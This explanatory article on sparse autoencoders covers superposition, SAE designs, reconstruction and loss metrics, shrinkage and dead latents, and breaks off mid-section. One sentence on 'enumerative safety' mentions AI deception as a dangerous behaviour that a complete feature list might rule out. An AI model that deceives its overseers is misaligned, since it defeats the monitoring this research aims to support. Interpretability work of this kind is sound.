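# Failure modes and evaluation of sparse autoencoder features

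## What is a sparse dictionary, and what is it supposed to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, so researchers also call it a sparse dictionary. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers hope that each dictionary entry stands for one concept the larger network represents, so that a person could read a short list of active concepts instead of a long list of numbers.

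### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any one layer, the token has an activation, a vector of perhaps 768 numbers in a small model and several thousand in a large one. Interpreting this vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Larger models have polysemantic neurons too. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found many early-layer neurons that each fire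 on a large collection of unrelated word sequences.

The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. Adding more of that direction to the activation makes the concept more strongly present. The superposition hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so reading along one also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. Interference does limited damage as long as few features are present on any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, but cautioned that it was very unclear how much would generalise to real ones.

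*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through nearly the smallest possible example, in which two features share a single number $h$. Each feature is present (1) or absent (0), independently and with probability $p$, and the network stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ shows which. If both are present, they cancel and $h = 0$, the same value as when neither is present. Both are present with probability $p^2$, which is tiny for rare features. A nonlinear decoder that takes the positive part of $h$ as feature 1 and the negative part as feature 2 explains $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance of each feature, or about 95% at $p = 0.05$. A linear decoder explains at most half, however rare the features are.

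The trade becomes much better with more dimensions. If at most $k$ of $d$ features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(d/k)$ is enough to recover them, according to classical results that Shi and colleagues review. These results hold when the directions are known and suitably spread out, and the decoder searches for a sparse solution.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can arise without it. For example, if two orthogonal features lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic but there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues argue that the training objective can also favour polysemantic neurons. In their example, four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and a single neuron can only be on or off. The prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln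 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron fires on one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it fires on two, so training favours the neuron that fires on two. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples. SAEs rely on both assumptions. If a network stores a concept in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form, a sum of fixed directions does not match its structure.

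### The autoencoder

If the hypotheses hold, each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list. Finding that list from a large sample of unlabeled activations is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. An SAE is one approach to it, using two matrices and a simple nonlinear function.

Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $M$ units, called latents, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the result. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use in *SynthSAEBench*:

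$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$. The SAE takes the dot product of this row with the centred activation, adds the latent's own bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$, and applies the activation rule $\sigma$, which sets most of the results to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength $f_i$. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant starting point that all tokens share. (Some versions leave out the subtraction in the encoder.) Training minimises

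$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use too many latents, with a weight $\lambda$ that the experimenter chooses. The third is optional and is mainly meant to keep latents from falling out of use. No term measures meaning or how the language model later uses the activation.

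Four designs are common, and they differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with L1: negative values become zero, and the penalty is the sum of all latent strengths.
- JumpReLU: each latent has a learned threshold below which its strength is zero, and the penalty is the number of active latents.
- TopK: only the $k$ strongest latents on each token survive, with no penalty term.
- BatchTopK: only the $n \times k$ strongest values across a batch of $n$ tokens survive, so one token can use more latents than another.

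There are several kinds of sparse autoencoder because the number of active latents changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training can't minimize it directly. The L1 sum is a smooth substitute, but it penalizes the strength of activations as well as their number. Halving the encoder's output and doubling the decoder's weights also halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Designers usually prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train on the count itself, using an approximate gradient near each threshold. With TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the experimenter sets the count directly and doesn't have to tune $\lambda$. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept this advantage but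 let the count vary between samples; one of their dictionaries used a single latent on some samples and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch rule with one global threshold so that the result for a token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Other variants include Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries.

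All of these encoders are crude compared with the iterative search methods of classical dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose a crude encoder partly for this reason, because a stronger search might recover structure from the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

### An example with two features and two latents

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates, and the network represents "this text is in French" as the direction $(1, 0)$ and "this text is about law" as $(0.6, 0.8)$, both of length one. The first neuron is then polysemantic, because its value is 1 on French text and 0.6 on legal text.

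Two latents can recover the two features from the mixture. Their decoder directions are the two feature directions, their encoder directions are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, and they use ReLU with zero biases. An English legal text has the activation $(0.6, 0.8)$. The French latent computes $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$ and the legal latent computes $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the decoder returns $(0.6, 0.8)$ exactly. The French latent's encoder direction differs from its decoder direction because the encoder has to cancel the contribution of legal text along the French direction.

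A dictionary whose two latents just copy the two neurons also reconstructs every activation perfectly, so only the sparsity term of the loss distinguishes it from the other dictionary. On the English legal text, the copying dictionary activates both latents, at strengths 0.6 and 0.8, for an L1 penalty of 1.4. The other dictionary activates a single latent, for a penalty of 1.

Training can find the better dictionary in a favorable enough setting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, with one present on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them, one latent per feature. Real concepts are seldom independent, and many SAE failures result from this dependence.

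### Measuring a dictionary and testing its latents

The width of a dictionary is its number of latents, $M$ above. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. If 10% of tokens in the example are French only, 10% are legal only and the rest are neither, the good dictionary has an L0 of 0.2 and the copying one has an L0 of 0.3. Dictionaries for real models have far higher values. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the dictionaries in *SAEBench* at an L0 between 20 and 1000.

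Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation.

These numbers describe a dictionary as a whole and don't measure whether it captures a particular concept. To look for a particular concept, researchers often train a linear probe. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations, and fit a linear classifier, typically logistic regression, that predicts from the activation whether the concept is present. The result depends a good deal on the negative examples. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians may detect people in general if the negative examples are random tokens. If the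 data contain only people's names, the probe cannot distinguish a feature for politicians from one for anything political.

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only $k$ inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used it to locate neurons, and others have since applied it to latents. Karvonen and colleagues compare each latent's average strength on texts with and without the concept, keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference, and fit a classifier on those alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means one latent tracks the labelled concept closely.

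A probe finds only a correlation, so experimenters use ablation to test whether a latent affects the model's output. They run the model up to the chosen layer, set one latent's strength to zero, run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original. Zeroing latent $i$ subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation. When Bricken and colleagues did this to a latent that fires on Arabic script, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Chanin and colleagues also add back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors don't change the output too.

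### Why nobody can simply check the answer

The literature uses the word "feature" in two senses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for a unit of the SAE. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in the model's activation space that is tied to a concept and affects behaviour. Separate terms make the distinction clearer. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, usually taken to be a direction, and a latent is a unit of the dictionary. If a latent fires on French text, that is some evidence that the model has a feature for French. But the latent might cover only a fragment of that feature, or reflect a regularity of the text that the model never uses.

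How much a mismatch matters depends on what the dictionary is for. Bricken and colleagues hoped to monitor a model for particular features, to trace how much a feature contributed to a given output, and to change behaviour predictably by changing a feature's value. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a more ambitious hope called enumerative safety, in which a complete list of a model's features would support a guarantee against dangerous behaviour such as deception. Even a few missing or garbled features could undermine that guarantee. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes readers click on a headline. Researchers using SAEs this way can tolerate many bad latents, since they can follow up the promising ones and ignore the rest.

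Ideally, we would compare the latents with the model's true features, but nobody has a list of those for a language model. Training can therefore optimize only for reconstruction and sparsity, and a dictionary can do very well on both while its latents are wrong. The one-number code $h = f_1 - f_2$ is an example. A dictionary with latents $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ reconstructs $h$ perfectly and never has more than one latent active. But when both features are present, neither latent is active, so at $p = 0.05$ each latent misses 5% of the cases where its feature is present. No other dictionary could do better, because $h$ is the same when both features are present as when neither is. The explained variance is 1 despite these misses. Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct everything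 by having an entry for every possible activation, but it would reveal no structure.

So researchers judge the quality of an SAE indirectly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines this quality as the degree to which an SAE's latents align with meaningful features, and the benchmark suite it audits uses proxy metrics to estimate it. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric that could serve the same purpose as test loss elsewhere in machine learning. They tried the total information in the dictionary and its codes, but found that it did not generally match their own sense of which latents were interpretable. Instead, they inspected latents by hand, checked how often they fired, measured reconstruction error, and experimented on toy models with known features.

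The substitutes also provide evidence for different claims, which Shi and colleagues arrange on a scale. A successful probe shows that information about a concept is available in the activation. Good reconstruction can show that the dictionary can replace the activation without disturbing the model's output. Showing that the model uses a particular direction requires an intervention such as ablation. A latent can do well on one of these tests and fail another. For example, a short description may predict almost perfectly when a latent fires, even though the model doesn't use that latent.

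## How well does a dictionary reproduce the model's activations?

Explained variance means little on its own, because using more latents per token usually raises it. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. Researchers therefore report error and sparsity together. They train several dictionaries with the same method at different sparsities and plot each one's error against its L0, which gives the method's sparsity–fidelity frontier. Papers that propose a new kind of SAE usually support it by showing that its curve lies below the old one at equal width.

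### Reading the plot

The vertical axis shows the error, often as the share of variance left unexplained ($1 - R^2$), and the curve normally falls as L0 grows. Two methods can be compared by their difference in error at the same number of active latents (the vertical gap between their curves) or by their difference in active latents at the same error (the horizontal gap). Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) report their main result in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* as a horizontal gap. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for comparable fidelity.

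The gap between dictionary designs can depend on L0. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs, each with about 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B. Below an L0 of 100, the designs were clearly separated, with BatchTopK first, TopK second and ReLU last. Between 100 and 500, most performed almost equally well. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing methods across an L0 range of 20 to 200, against baselines trained in the same way.

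Width is the most obvious source of unfair comparisons. With 32 active latents, a dictionary of 16 million entries can express far more combinations than one of 16,000, so it reaches a low error more easily. Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing errors across widths isn't fair. Comparing at equal width isn't always fair either, because a training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute than one for a ReLU SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compensated by giving the ReLU baseline 50% more latents, and the Gated SAEs still performed better.

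The choice of tokens also affects explained variance, because language models produce a few activations far larger than the rest. Suppose 999 tokens lie at distance 1 from the mean activation and one token lies at distance 100. The squared distances add up to 999 + 10,000 = 10,999. A dictionary that reproduces the one large activation and returns the mean for every other token has an explained variance of $1 - 999/10{,}999$, or about 91%, even though it captures nothing about 99.9% of the tokens.

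Research groups handle this differently. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), an open suite of dictionaries for the Qwen models, discarded extremely large activations during training. In two of the models, these occurred mostly on the first token of a text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a similar suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, averaged its scores over 2,048 sequences, leaving out the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a text. Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to length one, which gives all tokens roughly equal weight. Each choice is reasonable, but percentages computed under different rules are not comparable.

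### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

Squared error treats all directions alike, and the language model does not. An error may be harmless in a direction that later layers ignore and damaging in one that they rely on. To measure the damage, researchers splice the dictionary into the model:

1. They run the model on a text up to the chosen layer and record the activation $x$ of each token.
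2. They encode and decode $x$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. They put $\hat{x}$ in the place of $x$ and run the remaining layers.
4. They compare the resulting next-token predictions with those of the untouched model.

The usual comparison is the rise in cross-entropy. This is the model's ordinary prediction loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities $p_i$ of all possible next tokens with the probabilities $q_i$ after splicing:

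$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence picks up changes that cross-entropy misses. Suppose the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and splicing swaps the last two. If the first token comes next, the cross-entropy does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.04. Cross-entropy can also improve on some tokens and worsen on others, and these changes can cancel in the average. KL divergence is never negative, so its values on different tokens cannot cancel.

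Squared error and spliced loss often move together. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. But at the same squared error, their TopK dictionaries raised the loss less than other designs did. The relation also depends on where in the network the dictionary is trained. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers, on the outputs of MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately), and on the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their outputs. The unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three sites, but the loss consistently rose more for the residual stream. A likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, whereas an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it. In the 1-billion-parameter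 model, a higher L0 and a greater width each improved fidelity, with no significant effect on how well a language model could explain the latents.

### The loss-recovered score

A rise in loss is hard to judge without a scale. Many papers therefore compare it with the rise that follows from deleting the activation altogether, that is, from replacing it with a vector of zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

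A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0%. Suppose the model's loss is 2.4 with its original activations, 12.4 with zeros in their place and 2.6 with the reconstruction. The score is $1 - 0.2/10$, or 98%.

A rise of 0.2 is large for a language model. It means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The score still looks nearly perfect because the baseline is so bad. Later layers never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation, and the model's predictions can collapse when they do.

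Mean ablation is a less extreme baseline. It replaces every activation with the average activation, so the later layers still receive whatever all tokens have in common. Explained variance also uses the average as its baseline. If mean ablation gave a loss of 6.4 in the example, the same dictionary's score would drop to $1 - 0.2/4$, or 95%.

With either baseline, the score depends on how much the model relies on that layer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested dictionaries on the MLP outputs of Pythia-2.8B, whose clean loss was 1.970. Splicing in a dictionary raised the loss by nearly the same amount at layer 16 (0.0079) and layer 20 (0.0076), but the loss-recovered scores were 80.3% and 94.3%. The scores differ almost entirely because zeroing the layer's output raises the loss by 0.132 at layer 20, against 0.040 at layer 16. Comparisons between layers or between models should therefore use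 the rise in loss itself, as McDougall and colleagues do.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale: the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a language model as good as the spliced one. When they spliced their dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary had a loss-recovered score of 98.2%. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute, and the 10% does not mean that the dictionary captured a tenth of what GPT-4 represents. Using this scale requires knowing how the model's loss depends on compute, which outsiders often don't know for a commercial model.

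### Training on the model's output

An SAE can be trained directly on the loss after splicing, if that loss is what matters. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* because they suspected that ordinary SAEs use latents for patterns in the text that hardly affect the model's predictions. Their end-to-end SAEs replace the reconstruction term with the KL divergence between the original and the spliced predictions. They keep the usual L1 penalty, and the language model's weights stay frozen.

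They compared three dictionaries that do similar damage at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Each began with 46,080 latents.

| What the dictionary trains to match | L0 | Latents still in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation (ordinary SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the activations of later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

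The dictionary trained only on the output needs well under half as many active latents as the ordinary one, but its loss doesn't require $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$. After splicing, the activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with the ordinary SAE, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Retraining the dictionary with another random seed also produced quite different latents. Evidently many sets of directions can produce the right output, so producing it is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses. Braun and colleagues added the term for later layers to address this. It brought the later activations close to those of the ordinary SAE and made the latents similar across seeds, while keeping most of the gain in sparsity. Their end-to-end methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

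*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) gets most of the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. Karvonen trained SAEs in the ordinary way, then switched to an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This removed 20–50% of the rise in cross-entropy. A small, rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of that gain, which suggests that much of the damage comes from a simple, easily corrected error. Since such a small change can shift the frontier this much, a gap between two methods need not mean that their latents represent different things. McDougall and colleagues applied this kind of fine-tuning to a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

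Lower loss did not reliably produce better latents. When Karvonen tested the dictionaries on SAEBench, a test suite by Karvonen and colleagues, fine-tuning improved some scores and worsened others. SAEs trained end to end from the start reached a similar cross-entropy but did notably worse on several tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. One possible cause is that end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, so it cannot shuffle activations from different texts together. Karvonen also raises the possibility that the end-to-end latents are closer to the model's real computation, which may be too tangled to score well on tests based on human concepts. The results so far do not settle which explanation is right.

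### Does a better curve mean better latents?

The argument for judging dictionaries by the frontier rests on the hypothesis that each activation is a sum of a few features. If so, a dictionary of exactly those features would reconstruct activations well with few active latents. So if one dictionary reconstructs better than another at the same L0, it is probably closer to the true features.

The hypothesis implies that the true features make a good sparse code. The last step assumes the converse, that a good sparse code consists of the true features, and so uses sparsity as a proxy for interpretability.

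Sparse reconstruction has worked to some extent as a stand-in for interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that training for it produced many latents that people can interpret. Accurate reconstruction also matters in itself to anyone tracing how a model computes an answer, because the explanation omits whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Karvonen notes that in such analyses the reconstruction error is often among the most important contributors to the result.

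But a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction has not brought matching improvements in the latents. In a blind study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, human raters found Gated and ReLU latents similarly interpretable. The results did not establish whether either was better, even though the Gated SAEs had a much better trade-off. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but do best on most of the tests of concept detection and separation at commonly used sparsity levels.

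In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) constructed a case in which an incorrect dictionary scores better on the frontier than the correct one. They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 present per sample, and built a dictionary from the true feature directions. With an average of only 5 active latents per sample, this correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of 2.73, although its latents were mixtures of correlated features. When too few latents are active to cover every feature present, a latent lowers the average error by including part of the features that tend to occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error in this situation, so training would move an SAE away from the correct dictionary even if it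 started there.

At an L0 of 11, the trained SAE recovered the features exactly, so the bias toward mixtures arises when L0 is below the true number of active features. Nobody knows that number for a language model, so choosing L0 is itself a problem. Matching Pursuit SAEs provide further evidence. They use a stronger search to choose their latents and reconstruct synthetic activations best, but they recover the underlying features less well.

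Karvonen and colleagues call a good frontier necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is too strong at low L0, where a perfect dictionary would score worse than an imperfect one. A large rise in loss is still a good reason not to use a dictionary to trace a model's computation, but there is little reason to trust a dictionary's latents more because it has a small lead on the frontier.

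## Why do some latents never fire, fire constantly or fire too weakly?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if some of its latents are dead or dense. A dead latent does not fire over a long stretch of data, and a dense latent fires on a large share of tokens, commonly more than 10%. Researchers can find both kinds by recording how often each latent fires, without interpreting any of them. Shrinkage is harder to spot because the affected latents fire on the right tokens, but too weakly. The L1 penalty directly causes this shrinkage, which several newer SAE designs try to remove.

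### How the L1 penalty weakens latents

Suppose an activation contains one feature with strength $a$, and the dictionary has a latent that points in exactly the right direction. If the latent fires with strength $z$, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The derivative, $-2(a-z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the best choice is $z = 0$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent strength of 0.8, a feature of strength 0.25 gets only 0.05, and any feature weaker than 0.2 gets 0. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every feature, so weak features lose the largest share.

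Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, looked for this effect in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained ReLU dictionaries of 2,048 latents with an L1 penalty and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the originals.

That comparison overstates shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction tends to be too short even without a penalty. In their paper on Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the mean squared length of an unbiased reconstruction equals that of the activations minus the mean squared error. If the error is 19% of the squared length, the reconstruction keeps 81% of it and is about 90% as long as the original. They instead measure shrinkage by finding the single factor that minimizes the error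 when every reconstruction is multiplied by it. A factor above 1 indicates shrinkage. ReLU SAEs shrink reconstructions even by this stricter measure, and the factor they needed grew as the penalty became stronger.

### Four repairs

The simplest fix for latents that fire too weakly is to rescale their activations after training. Wright and Sharkey gave each latent a scaling factor, froze the encoder, and trained the scaling factors and the decoder without a sparsity penalty. Every latent still fires on the same tokens, so L0 does not change. Squared error fell by 9%, and the increase in the model's perplexity (the exponential of its cross-entropy) from splicing in the dictionary fell by 24%. Training only the scaling factors reduced them by 6% and 16%. When they trained the encoder too, the dictionaries lost most of their sparsity.

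A frozen encoder keeps its existing errors. Wright and Sharkey describe one called regression dilution. The rarer a feature is, the larger the share of its latent's firings that come from interference by other features, and this noise lowers the strength that the SAE learns. Changes to the decoder cannot remove the noise. They also found that latents that fired more often needed larger corrections, with a correlation of 0.79 between the logarithm of a latent's frequency and its learned scaling factor. The simple derivation predicts that frequency should not matter, because it multiplies both terms of the loss equally.

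Gated SAEs address the problem during training. The encoder of an ordinary SAE has two jobs, deciding whether a latent fires and estimating how strongly. Only the first needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE therefore computes two numbers for each latent, a gate $g_i$ and a magnitude $m_i$, and combines them:

$$f_i(x) = \mathbb{1}[g_i(x) > 0] \cdot \text{ReLU}(m_i(x))$$

The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction, but each has its own scale and bias, so the design adds only two parameters per latent. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate. If the penalty lowers the gate's value from 1 to 0.8, the latent still fires, and the magnitude can stay at 1.

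The step function in the gate passes no gradient, so the reconstruction error alone would not train the gate to select latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a second reconstruction, made from the gate values, and train the gate to keep it accurate too. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the penalised gate values do not influence the decoder directions. Performance fell when they let the second reconstruction's error change the decoder.

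The correction factor for Gated SAEs was close to 1, so the design does remove shrinkage, but this explains only a small part of its advantage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze all the directions of trained ReLU SAEs and learned a new scale and bias for the magnitudes. This also removed the shrinkage, yet most of the gap to the Gated SAEs remained. The L1 penalty evidently also leads to worse encoder or decoder directions, which rescaling after training cannot fix. Gated SAEs reduce this harm but don't eliminate it, because the penalty still helps determine the encoder directions through the gate.

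JumpReLU avoids shrinkage because its penalty depends on how many latents are active, not on how strongly they fire. In the one-feature example, the loss is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda$ if the latent fires and $a^2$ if it does not, so the latent should fire at full strength whenever $a^2 > \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.04$, the cut-off is again 0.2, but features of strength 1 and 0.25 keep their full strength. Weak features still disappear, as they must in any sparse code.

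A learned threshold also handles interference better than ReLU does. Suppose other features often push a latent's input slightly above zero when its own feature is absent. With ReLU, the only way to prevent these false firings is to lower the latent's bias, which weakens its correct firings by the same amount. JumpReLU sets inputs below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

JumpReLU's main drawback is that the original recipe can be hard to train. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong forum post, describes runs that looked broken for the first billion tokens because L0 hardly fell, and that needed about two billion tokens to succeed. It recommends a later recipe from Anthropic. TopK is simpler and also avoids L1 shrinkage, but it gives every token the same number of active latents and, without further measures, can leave most latents dead.

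### Why a dead latent stays dead

SAEs learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight according to its effect on the loss. For an SAE with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the gradients for latent $i$ on one token are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{1}[f_i > 0]\,\big(\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)\,(x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

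where $w_i$ is its encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. Both are zero when the latent does not fire. A latent that fires on no token in the training data therefore gets no gradient at all, however useful it could be in another position. It can recover only if something else changes, such as the decoder bias, which all latents share, or, in a TopK SAE, the latents that keep outcompeting it.

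A latent can die in several ways. A strong L1 penalty can push it to zero, as in the derivation above. Too high a learning rate can move its encoder direction so far in one step that it stops firing. Common optimisers can also contribute, because they keep a running average of past gradients, which is out of date for a latent that has not fired for a long time. If the latent then fires once, it may receive a disproportionately large update that stops it firing again.

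Dead latents waste computation and make a dictionary's width misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In comparisons with other dictionaries, it should count as having 12 million latents. Dead latents can also distort comparisons between designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the poor scores of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 on synthetic data to dead latents rather than to a basic flaw in the design.

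Reported death rates also depend on how long researchers wait for a latent to fire. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, whereas other groups use a few hundred thousand examples or fewer. A latent for a very rare concept could count as dead under the shorter test but not the longer one.

### Attempts to revive them

Anthropic's first remedy, in 2023, was resampling. At intervals during training, the researchers gave dead latents new weights that pointed towards activations the dictionary reconstructed badly. The next remedy, ghost gradients, made a separate reconstruction from the dead latents alone and used its gradient to update them even though they weren't firing.

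It was never quite clear why ghost gradients helped. In February 2024, Tom Conerly reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Apparently some of the benefit came from helping latents that were not dead. Anthropic revised its view of the method a month later.

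In tests by Gao and colleagues, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They used two measures to reduce this. They initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, so that the latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead latents with the strongest inputs to reconstruct whatever the live latents missed. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their dictionary of 16 million were dead, which is still more than a million.

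Newer SAE designs differ in what they need to prevent dead latents. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs trained without resampling and in TopK SAEs trained with the auxiliary loss. Their original Gated SAEs needed resampling, but a modified penalty that multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction removed that need.

### Latents that are dead before training starts

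Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that many latents are dead before the first training step, whereas the methods above treat death as something that goes wrong during training. They had noticed that identical settings gave almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The rate also varied within ESM3, another protein model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

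They attribute this to some coordinates of the activation having a large and nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder direction has length one and a weight of +0.01 on that coordinate, the coordinate adds 10 to the latent's input. The rest of the activation typically adds or subtracts only about 1, so the latent always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the coordinate subtracts 10, and the latent never fires.

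In general, an activation is the sum of its mean $\mu$ and a deviation from that mean, so before the activation rule applies, and with the biases at zero, the latent's input is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token, so all the information about a particular token is in the second. Simon and colleagues compare the sizes of the two terms with the ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They compute it after rescaling all token vectors to the same length, because differences in length would otherwise hide the effect.

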